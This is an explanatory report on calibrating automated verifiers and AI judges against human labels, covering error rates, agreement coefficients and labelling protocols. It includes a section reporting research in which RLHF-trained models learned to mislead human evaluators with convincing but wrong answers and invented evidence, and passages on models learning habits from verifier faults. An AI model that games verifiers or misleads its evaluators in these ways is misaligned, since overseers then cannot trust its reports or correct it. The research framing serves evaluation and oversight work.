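# Calibrating Automated Verifiers Against Human Judgement and Stating What a Pass Does Not Establish

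## What automated verifiers are and how their errors are counted

An automated verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects the output of an AI system without a person reading it. It may be a set of software tests, a rule that compares an answer with an answer key, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a second AI model with written instructions. Developers use verifiers because AI systems produce far more output than people can read. They use the verdicts to calculate benchmark scores, decide whether to release a product, and train new models.

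Verifiers sometimes reject good work and accept bad work. Calibrating a verifier means measuring these errors, usually by comparing its verdicts with people's judgement of the same outputs, and then accounting for them when using the verdicts. Even a verifier with no measurable errors checks only part of what people care about, so anyone who relies on one also has to state what a pass does not establish.

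### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers extract the final answer from a response, standardise its notation and compare it with a reference answer, as text, as a number within some tolerance, or by symbolic algebra. The verdict can depend heavily on these steps. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested four widely used checkers on them. One accepted 95.2 per cent of the rewrites and another accepted 53.8 per cent. For one checker, spacing and punctuation accounted for 93 per cent of the failures. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) changed only how a strict text matcher located the number in a response, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose by 60 percentage points.

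Software tests check an output by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, passes a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Final-state checks extend this idea to agents, AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may end its transcript by reporting that a flight is booked, while the check looks for the reservation in the database. Some of these checks are strict. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the AppWorld benchmark counts a task as complete only when every check passes.

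A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that this check does not establish whether the statement captures the intended problem.

Other verifiers are models. A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences or labelled examples to give outputs a numerical score. It becomes a verifier once someone sets a passing threshold. An AI judge is a language model that reads the output and returns a verdict, often using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. The judge in *Rubricon* (2026) assesses one criterion at a time, which let the researchers compare its verdicts with expert labels on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs.

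Many recent verifiers combine an AI judge with evidence collected by software. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of consumer tasks for agents, gives its AI judge a rubric and a record of everything that changed in the simulated environment. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents on the work of senior engineers, includes deterministic checks, such as the project's own tests, for 44 of its 60 tasks. An AI judge receives the results of these checks as evidence, but they are never used as the score.

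### Three uses

A benchmark score is often a pass rate, the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, so a faulty verifier produces a wrong score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found faults, including a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the answer key gave 96.124991…. The score rose to 95 per cent after repairs to the grading and the tasks and a switch to less restrictive software around the model.

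At a release gate, the verdicts decide whether a new version goes out, so a wrong verdict either blocks a sound release or lets a bad one through. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that a team replay a fixed set of its own tasks for every candidate, run each task several times, and compare the candidate with the current version under a rule it wrote down beforehand.

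Training is the most demanding use of a verifier. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several responses to a prompt and the verifier gives each a score of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely, including any that the verifier wrongly accepted.

The same verifier can supply both training rewards and evaluation scores. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, uses an exact-match rule, a symbolic maths checker, an AI judge and code tests for both. A model can then learn a bad habit from a fault in the verifier, and the evaluation can score that habit as correct. As a partial safeguard, the researchers had two judges from other model families regrade some of the outputs.

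### The steps behind a pass

The statement that an output "passed" combines four claims: that the verifier returned a yes, that the output met the criterion the verifier actually checks, that a competent person would agree with the verdict, and that the output has the property people wanted when they set up the check. Any of the first three can be true while the next is false.

Even a returned verdict may be wrong because the grading itself failed. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares the software that surrounds coding agents. Its first round of grading produced 85 errors because a disk had filled up, and regrading the suspect results removed them all. A test environment counts as reliable in the study only if a known good solution passes, the unrepaired code fails and repeated grading agrees. Xin notes that when a checker crashes on a wrong answer, it looks as if it had correctly rejected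 the answer. One of Xin's four checkers returned a verdict on only 87.3 per cent of the rewritten answers but was right on every one it judged, so its entire shortfall came from crashes and similar failures. Jarmak would record such runs as "indeterminate", along with any run where nobody can show that the verifier examined the intended version of the output. A pass for one version does not carry over to the next, however small the change.

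A deterministic program that runs properly seldom misapplies its criterion. An AI judge can misapply one by misreading the output or the rubric. The best judge in *Rubricon* gave matching verdicts on 97.2 per cent of criteria over eight repeated runs. Where the runs differed, at least one was wrong about whether the response met the criterion.

Other outputs meet the criterion but should not pass. One of Xin's checkers compares numbers with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or larger, so it counted 10,001 as 10,000. An output can also fail the criterion when it should pass. *Fyan* (2026), a paper on translating mathematical texts into Lean, describes an exercise on operators whose formal version adds an assumption of finite dimension. An automated audit rejected the formal version because the exercise does not state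 that assumption. The experts accepted it because the textbook assumes finite dimension throughout.

The last step, from a person's agreement to the wanted property, depends on which property the designers choose, as Gupta and Joshi note. Accepting a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning is a success if the target is a correct final answer, but a false acceptance if the target is valid reasoning. People also mislabel things, so agreement with an annotator can differ from correctness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) argues that error rates computed against fallible human labels measure that agreement.

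### Counting the errors

To count a verifier's errors, a team needs a calibration set, a set of outputs that each have the verifier's verdict and a reference label, usually assigned by a person. In these counts, "good" and "bad" mean what the reference label records.

A hypothetical verifier checks 1,000 outputs, of which 500 are good. It passes 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones.

| | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Total |
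|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Verifier rejects | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of good outputs that the verifier passes, here 450 out of 500, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, here 350 out of 500, or 0.7. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes, which is one minus the specificity, or 0.3. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are good, here 0.5.

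This verifier reports a pass rate of 60 per cent where the truth is 50. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same pair of error rates as their illustration and give the general relation:

expected pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × base rate + (1 − specificity)

For the imaginary verifier this comes to 0.6 × base rate + 0.3. A weak system with 20 per cent good outputs would score 42 per cent, and a strong one with 90 per cent would score 84. So the verifier flatters weak systems and shortchanges strong ones, and the crossover lies at 75 per cent. At that point it wrongly rejects 75 of 750 good outputs and wrongly passes 75 of 250 bad ones. The reported score is exactly right even though 150 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong. (Solving the relation for the base rate corrects a score, provided that the two error rates are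 known well enough.)

The multiplier in that relation is the Youden index, J, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the imaginary verifier, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, good and bad outputs pass equally often, as they do with a verifier that passes everything, and the verdict carries no information. When J is below 0, bad outputs pass more often than good ones. J is also the fraction of a real difference between two systems that appears in their scores, provided the verifier has the same error rates on both. If one system's rate of good outputs is 10 percentage points higher than the other's, the imaginary verifier reports a gap of 6 points.

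Real verifiers vary widely. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for a rule-based answer checker and an AI judge on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audits a verifier for scientific computing tasks, which accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. The table shows these results as the rates above.

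| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary verifier | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.600 | |
| Rule-based answer checker | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI judge | 0.838 | 0.664 | 0.502 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Reward model | 0.608 | 0.980 | 0.588 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Scientific task verifier | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.981 | *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* |

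The AI judge is somewhat worse than the imaginary verifier, so the example's numbers are plausible. The reward model has almost the same J as the imaginary verifier but errs in the opposite direction. On the same 1,000 outputs, it would pass about 304 good and 10 bad, for a pass rate of 31 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the imaginary verifier. J alone therefore does not determine the pass rate, and a team has to publish both rates.

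Researchers made the bad outputs for testing the reward model and the scientific verifier by corrupting good ones. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the verifiers' specificities may be lower in practice. Averages can also hide differences between types of output. In the scientific audit, the verifier wrongly rejected six of the 24 valid geometric outputs but no valid outputs of other types.

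Specificity can be very low. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public code tests caught 82 to 91 per cent of wrong programs, and that constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35 to 56 per cent of wrong answers. A language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught 9 to 13 per cent of the wrong ones. It rejected few correct answers, so its rejections were trustworthy, but it also passed roughly nine in ten wrong answers, which made its passes much less trustworthy.

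Readers who compare sources should check which class each author treats as "positive". Jarmak, for example, counts a defect as positive, so a true positive rate of 80 per cent in that monograph means that the grader flagged 80 per cent of the defects. In this report's terms, that is a specificity of 0.8.

### Two meanings of calibration

Calibrating a verifier means the same thing as calibrating a thermometer or a scale. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration in two steps. The first relates an instrument's readings to known standards, with their uncertainties; the second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. For a verifier, the outputs with reference labels serve as the standards, and the verdicts are the readings. Altering the instrument, for example by rewriting an AI judge's instructions, is a different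 operation, which JCGM calls *adjustment of a measuring system*. JCGM says that calibration must come before adjustment and is usually needed again afterwards.

The committee's definition applies to quantities, but pass and fail are categories. The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), adds a chapter on classification with a separate entry for "examination calibration".

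In machine learning, "calibration" usually has a narrower meaning, probability calibration: about 80 per cent of the outputs to which a system assigns confidence 0.8 should be correct. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) writes this condition as P(z = 1 | p̂ = p) ≈ p, where z is 1 for a correct output and p̂ is the stated probability. The expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a system falls short of it. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, compute this error by sorting labels into ten bins by stated confidence and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the observed rate of agreement with a chosen target. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.

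Calibration error depends a good deal on the target that confidence is compared with. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, and the models' stated confidence tracked their own repeated answers more closely than it tracked human labels. A low error shows that confidence matches agreement with the target, even if the target itself is wrong.

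A system can have either kind of calibration without the other. A judge that attached confidence 0.5 to each of the 1,000 outputs in the running example would satisfy the probability condition, since half of them are good, but would be useless for telling good from bad. The imaginary verifier states no probabilities, but anyone who knows its sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true share of good outputs, 50 per cent, from its pass rate of 60 per cent.

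## Human judgement as the reference standard

Calculating the imaginary verifier's error rates requires knowing which 500 of the 1,000 outputs are good. Usually a human labeller makes that judgement, and labellers make mistakes too. How their mistakes affect the measured rates depends on whether the verifier makes the same ones.

Labelling errors can make a verifier look worse or better than it is. Suppose a verifier with a true sensitivity of 0.9 and a true specificity of 0.7 is tested on 500 good and 500 bad outputs. If the labellers get a random 10 per cent of each group wrong, they call 500 outputs good, of which 450 really are. The verifier passes 420 of those 500, so its measured sensitivity is 0.84, and by the same arithmetic its measured specificity is 0.64. If instead the labellers' only mistakes are to call 50 convincing bad outputs good, and the verifier passes all 50 as well,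 measured sensitivity rises to 0.91 and specificity to 0.78. Comparing the verifier's results with the labels does not reveal these shared mistakes.

### What makes labels fit for calibration

Jarmak wants domain experts to write the rubric, because only someone who knows medicine can decide which omissions matter in a medical summary. The wording has to be specific enough for two experts to apply separately. If the rubric asks for "high quality", each rater will use their own standard, whereas a rule that every requested behaviour must be present gives both the same thing to check. Labellers may also need more than subject knowledge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, give each candidate labeller practice cases, some of them ambiguous, and assess how carefully the candidate reasons, whether or not the answers match their own.

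Labellers should not see the verifier's verdict before giving theirs. In one part of *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, people read an AI judge's verdict and reasoning and then said whether they agreed. The majority agreed with the judge every time. The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, so the result may reflect the judge's persuasiveness as much as its accuracy. Hiding which system wrote the output also helps, especially if the labels will be used to choose between two systems.

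At least two people should label each item independently, since a single labeller's habits are invisible until someone else labels the same items. Jarmak recommends that they then inspect their disagreements, revise the rubric and label fresh items, because they will remember the ones they have discussed. Jarmak's example is a 2025 project by Cemri and colleagues, in which six annotators repeated this cycle until their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, reached 0.88. The team tested an automated annotator only after that.

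Some labelled items must stay out of the judge's prompts, examples and threshold-setting, so that the final test measures how the judge performs on new cases. A random split does not guarantee this, because two outputs for the same case can land on opposite sides, which in effect gives the judge the answer before the test.

### One protocol, step by step

Goldfarb and colleagues built AI judges for the way language models report the news. Their procedure runs in this order:

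1. Senior practitioners look at the same AI outputs in structured interviews and explain how they would assess them.
2. A small internal group turns the transcripts into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. The group revises them on concrete examples until outside experts can apply them consistently.
3. A largely different pool of experts labels a set of outputs, and nobody sees anyone else's labels. A senior expert settles each disagreement. If one standard keeps causing trouble, the team rewrites it. The target is 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance agreement.
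4. The team freezes the standards and tunes the AI judge against the expert labels. It stops when agreement no longer improves or when the judge is about as reliable as the experts.
5. The team runs the finished judge on a held-out test set.

The freeze in step 4 matters because a team that can still edit its standards can raise agreement by changing them to fit the judge's verdicts.

On the held-out set, two experts sorted about 150 cited sources into six types with an agreement (alpha) of 0.83. Alpha was 0.72 for whether a response was politically neutral and 0.65, just short of the target, for the direction of any political lean. The judge's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.81, 0.86 and 0.79 against the adjudicated labels. These results are respectable, but alpha and F1 are different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether the judge agrees with the experts as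 well as the experts agree with each other.

The researchers also asked two coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality without seeing any expert labels. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 at spotting bad sources, while the agents reached 0.30 and 0.03. Part of this gap may exist because the experts had decided that all commercial and informal content counts as bad, a definition the agents had to guess.

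When the experts still disagree after discussion, a larger panel votes and the majority label becomes final. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a single label per item "collapses ambiguity that may itself be substantively meaningful".

### When more than one label is right

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines the effects of losing that ambiguity. Rating indeterminacy means that a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Suppose two people read a summary and both think that "fluent" and "not fluent" are defensible. If the form allows only one answer, one person may choose "fluent" when in doubt and the other "not fluent". The data then show a disagreement even though both people hold the same view. A judge will look excellent if it happens to resolve doubt as the labellers do, and poor if it resolves doubt the other way.

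The researchers measure this habit with β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They gave several commercial language models 11 rating tasks, asking each model once for a single answer and once for every answer it considered reasonable, with ten samples per item. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across the models, so when one model answered "not fluent" it would also have accepted "fluent" about a tenth of the time, while another would have done so about half the time.

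They then picked the judge that scored best on the usual agreement measures and tested it on two practical tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. That judge performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one their own method selected. In one case, choosing it added 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs.

The evidence about people is weaker. The existing datasets held only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume values of β for people, and they used the range they had seen in the models. How often human labellers give a definite answer when they mean "maybe" remains uncertain.

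The remedies take little effort. The best is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. Failing that, labellers can mark every answer they find reasonable. A team that already has forced-choice labels can have labellers answer both ways on a small subset, and in the experiments 100 such items worked almost as well as full data. A team should also keep the individual labels after adjudication. It can then calculate the verifier's error rates twice, counting the items labellers disagreed on first as good and then as bad. If the two results differ a lot, a single published figure is not very informative.

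### When labellers change their criteria

Freezing the standards assumes that people can work out what they want before they have seen most of the outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine industry practitioners tried to do this. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes automatic checks for each criterion and uses the person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades to choose among the checks. The standard task was to extract well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

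Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of these two also reported giving bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. People need criteria to grade outputs but discover those criteria by grading, a phenomenon the researchers call criteria drift.

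A study of nine people, with at most 40 minutes each on the tool, cannot establish how common this drift is, but it suggests that labels from the start and end of a session may reflect different criteria. The later protocols let criteria change at first and then freeze them. Goldfarb and colleagues revise their standards on examples before the freeze, and the annotators in Jarmak's example changed their definitions between rounds. After the freeze, there is no standard for a kind of failure nobody had seen before it. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to replace about 35 per cent of their test prompts as the subject changes, which should at least reveal such failures. A team that changes a criterion has to relabel the earlier items under the new wording, or its calibration set will mix two standards.

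### When wrong answers persuade

Careful labellers with a stable standard can still accept a wrong answer because it is well argued. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without telling them which was which. RLHF trains a language model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with a reward model.

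One study used 250 questions about long passages and 250 programming problems. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to the passage questions, with three minutes per question and the text in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the readers' verdicts with answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and the students' verdicts with the results of an average of 34 unit tests per program.

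After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table gives the labellers' error rates as percentages. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | All verdicts wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
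| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The students' specificity on the programs began at about 0.7, the same as the imaginary verifier's, and ended near 0.5. They spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. On the passages, the trained model invented evidence that readers found more convincing.

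The explanation is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the training process had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the answer. The reward model was never given the passage. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute the general risk. Wen and colleagues, in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, argue that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the passage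 imitates people who have no time to check a long text.

The critics have the stronger argument about the cause, because a model that cannot see the question's source material is a poor stand-in for ordinary RLHF. But the measurements of the labellers are still valid, whatever produced the outputs. The same people under the same conditions had quite different error rates on two versions of one model, so labelling accuracy measured on an old system may not carry over to a new one.

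Later work has studied what persuades people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. It was very high when people saw only arguments for the answer and lowest when they saw arguments for and against it together. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed the tactics of human and AI persuaders, some of whom had to argue for a false position. The AI persuaders relied more on flattery, analogy and mathematics, and the humans made more false statements. Persuaders very rarely made misleading statements without also making false ones (in 51 of 3,563 conversations), so labellers who check individual claims will usually find a false one when an argument is misleading.

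AI judges have the same weakness, so they and human labellers are quite likely to make the same mistakes on outputs like the 50 convincing ones in the opening example. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested remedies on ten judges that read images as well as text. Telling a judge to decide conservatively raised its rejection of wrong answers by 25 per cent on average, and having it answer the question itself first raised rejection by 13 per cent. The effect varied, and the conservative instruction made one judge slightly worse. Having human labellers answer first seems worth trying too.

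### Planted errors and later outcomes

One way to avoid relying on labellers is to put known errors into outputs and count how many the verifier finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, did this for AI checkers of economics papers that evaluate public policies. They wrote a classification of research errors, CRED, then measured recall, the share of the errors that a checker detects. The first reasoning models, some eighteen months earlier, had a recall of about 30 per cent. By February 2026 the best models missed one error in six, and in July the model Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99 per cent. The lowest cost of reaching 50 per cent recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

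That is very fast progress at finding planted errors. But recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a checker that objected to every paper would score 100 per cent. Recall on planted errors is a specificity, so in a table like the imaginary verifier's it fills in only the column of bad outputs. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did have an expert check whether reported errors were real, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99 per cent has no matching false-alarm rate. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test for papers, in which the checker must also locate the error, so vague complaints get no credit.

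A text without a planted error may have other errors, so a judge that flags it isn't necessarily wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that should have followed a set of source passages. The judges flagged some answers that avoided the planted falsehood. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none was clearly a false alarm: 22 answers contained a different real error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear.

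Natural errors also differ from planted ones. Whoever plants an error chooses a kind they have already thought of, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED covers every kind. Their 99 per cent comes from papers with one planted error each, and recall falls when there are several, as there often are in real papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI research and found an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they reviewed, or 83 per cent. This method measures how many flags are right, but not how many mistakes the checker missed.

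AI models did much worse on a small test with natural errors than the CRED figures would suggest. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several models four published theory papers, each with an error he had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate a rate, theory is a different field from policy evaluation, and the post appeared a month before the 99 per cent result. Still, the test is a reason to be careful about assuming that recall on planted errors carries over to natural ones.

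The other alternative is to wait for errors to come to light after publication. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and confirmed the errors with the papers' authors. The best model at the time, o3, found 21.1 per cent of them, and only 6.1 per cent of the errors it reported matched a known one. The scores are out of date, but the reference is good because the errors occurred naturally and had consequences. However, corrections take time, and a paper without one may simply have had no careful readers, so a checker that finds a real but unreported error can appear to have raised a false alarm.

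### When the verifier may be more accurate than the labellers

Some of this evidence supports the stronger view that the best verifiers now outperform the people who label for them. Further evidence comes from *Verifying the Verifiers: Unveiling Pitfalls and Potentials in Fact Verifiers*, a paper on fact-checking models that shares its main title with the CRED study. It drew examples from 14 benchmarks and found that about 16 per cent of the data was ambiguous or mislabelled, enough to change the ranking of the models. Over 1,000 experts helped to develop Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI, yet Jonathan P. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* cites a finding by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30 per cent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

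These figures show that reference labels are often wrong, but when a verifier disagrees with a label, the verifier may still be the one in error. In *To Err Is Human*, experts did not confirm 53 of the checker's 316 flags. The labels in *Eval-Pair Matrix* were mostly accurate, but they recorded only whether the answer repeated the planted falsehood, which is a narrower question than the one the judges answered. For a property such as political neutrality, the experts' standards define what counts as correct, so it is unclear what outperforming the experts would mean.

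Some researchers already rely on AI judges for work that few people could label at scale. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) have a model review each proof eight times against a reference, and accept the proof only if no review finds a substantive error. If the imaginary verifier worked this way and its eight verdicts were independent, it would pass fewer than one bad output in 10,000, but only 43 per cent of the good ones. Repeated reviews by one model are not independent, so all eight may miss the same error.

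Arguing with the judge is a bad way to settle a disagreement. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a short, confident objection made models change their answer 84.5 per cent of the time, and they were only 17.1 percentage points more likely to change it when it was wrong than when it was right. Showing the labeller the judge's reasoning risks anchoring them, as described above. Evidence that either side could check, such as a counterexample, a passage in the source or a failing test, can settle the disagreement. Toda reports that ChatGPT Pro occasionally produced counterexamples to false results, and checking a counterexample is usually much easier than finding one. A third person who has enough time and doesn't know which verdict came from the machine can then decide on the evidence. If neither side has such evidence, the item stays unresolved.

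The third person also needs to see some of the cases on which the verifier and the labellers agree. The imaginary verifier disagrees with the human labels on 200 of the 1,000 outputs. If the third person reviews only those 200 and sides with the verifier on 40, agreement rises from 80 to 84 per cent. Reviewing only disagreements cannot lower agreement, because every correction changes a label to match the verifier. It also misses any mistakes that the labellers and the verifier share, which are among the other 800 outputs. Reviewing a random sample of those 800 gives an estimate of the number of shared mistakes.

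## Measuring agreement between verifier and human

The imaginary verifier and the human labels agree on 800 of the 1,000 outputs. Whether 80 per cent is a good result depends on how often the two would agree by chance, how serious the disagreements are, and how closely a second person would have matched the same labels. Statisticians use several coefficients to assess these things, and a verifier can score well on one and badly on another.

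### What the coefficients measure

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If we treat the human labels as correct, it equals the verifier's accuracy. Some agreement happens by chance, since two raters who each toss a coin agree half the time on average.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two particular raters agree beyond the level that luck would produce:

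kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater passes an output. The imaginary verifier passes 60 per cent and the labellers pass 50 per cent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an output 30 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both would reject it 20 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.5). Chance agreement is therefore 0.5. Since the observed agreement is 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

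Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which suits pass/fail verdicts but not grades. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. In the usual quadratic version, the weight is the square of the difference between the two grades, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. The coefficient is one minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance.

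Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but the expected disagreement comes from all the raters' pooled labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a paper on replacing human annotators with AI judges, uses alpha because it can handle more than two raters, missing labels, and both categories and ordered grades. Pooling treats the raters as interchangeable, so alpha is best at measuring whether a group of raters shares a standard.

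Kappa can be low when nearly every item belongs to one category, even if the raters rarely disagree. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for such data. It uses kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For pass/fail verdicts, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two raters' pass rates, so it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

Rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho, measures how similarly two raters order the items. A judge that gives every essay ten marks too few has a rho of 1 but never awards the right mark. It could be used to pick the best essay, but not to apply a pass mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports absolute accuracy and rank-order agreement separately.

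### One verifier at three base rates

Suppose the imaginary verifier, with its sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, checks three sets of outputs that differ only in how many are good.

| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Agreement rises with the base rate because the verifier is better at recognising good outputs than bad ones. Kappa behaves differently because its numerator, the agreement above chance, equals 2 × J × base rate × (1 − base rate). With J at 0.6, that is 0.30 for the balanced set and 0.108 for the other two. The denominator is 0.228 when most outputs are good and 0.388 when most are bad, so kappa falls furthest in the set with few good outputs. Alpha falls further still in that set because it penalises the difference between the verifier's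 pass rate of 36 per cent and the labellers' pass rate of 10 per cent.

The verifier has the same error rates in every row. A reader given 88 per cent agreement for one verifier and a kappa of 0.60 for another could not tell that they were the same program. Neither kappas nor agreement percentages are comparable across datasets with different base rates.

AC1 avoids kappa's fall at high base rates, but it can be high even for a verifier that never rejects anything. At a base rate of 0.9, such a verifier agrees with the labels 90 per cent of the time and has an AC1 of 0.89, both higher than the imaginary verifier's scores. Its kappa is 0. The safest practice is to publish the four counts (good outputs passed, good outputs rejected, bad outputs passed and bad outputs rejected), from which readers can calculate any of these coefficients and both error rates.

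### Comparing the verifier with a second human

A kappa of 0.6 might be excellent if people barely agree on the task, and poor if they nearly always agree. Many researchers therefore compare the verifier's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. Both figures have to use the same coefficient and come from the same items, because the base rate and the difficulty of the items affect them.

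*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items. It leaves out each annotator in turn and checks, for each item, whether the AI judge or the omitted annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. For example, if the remaining two say "pass", the judge says "pass" and the omitted annotator says "fail", the judge wins that item. A tie counts as a win for both.

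The judge beats that annotator if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper, and the researchers set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

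The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large labelling projects. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. They repeatedly resample the items, draw several human labels for each, swap one for the judge's label and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the swap may increase disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by at most a tenth. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.70, the mixed panel must stay above 0.67. Eighteen newer models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

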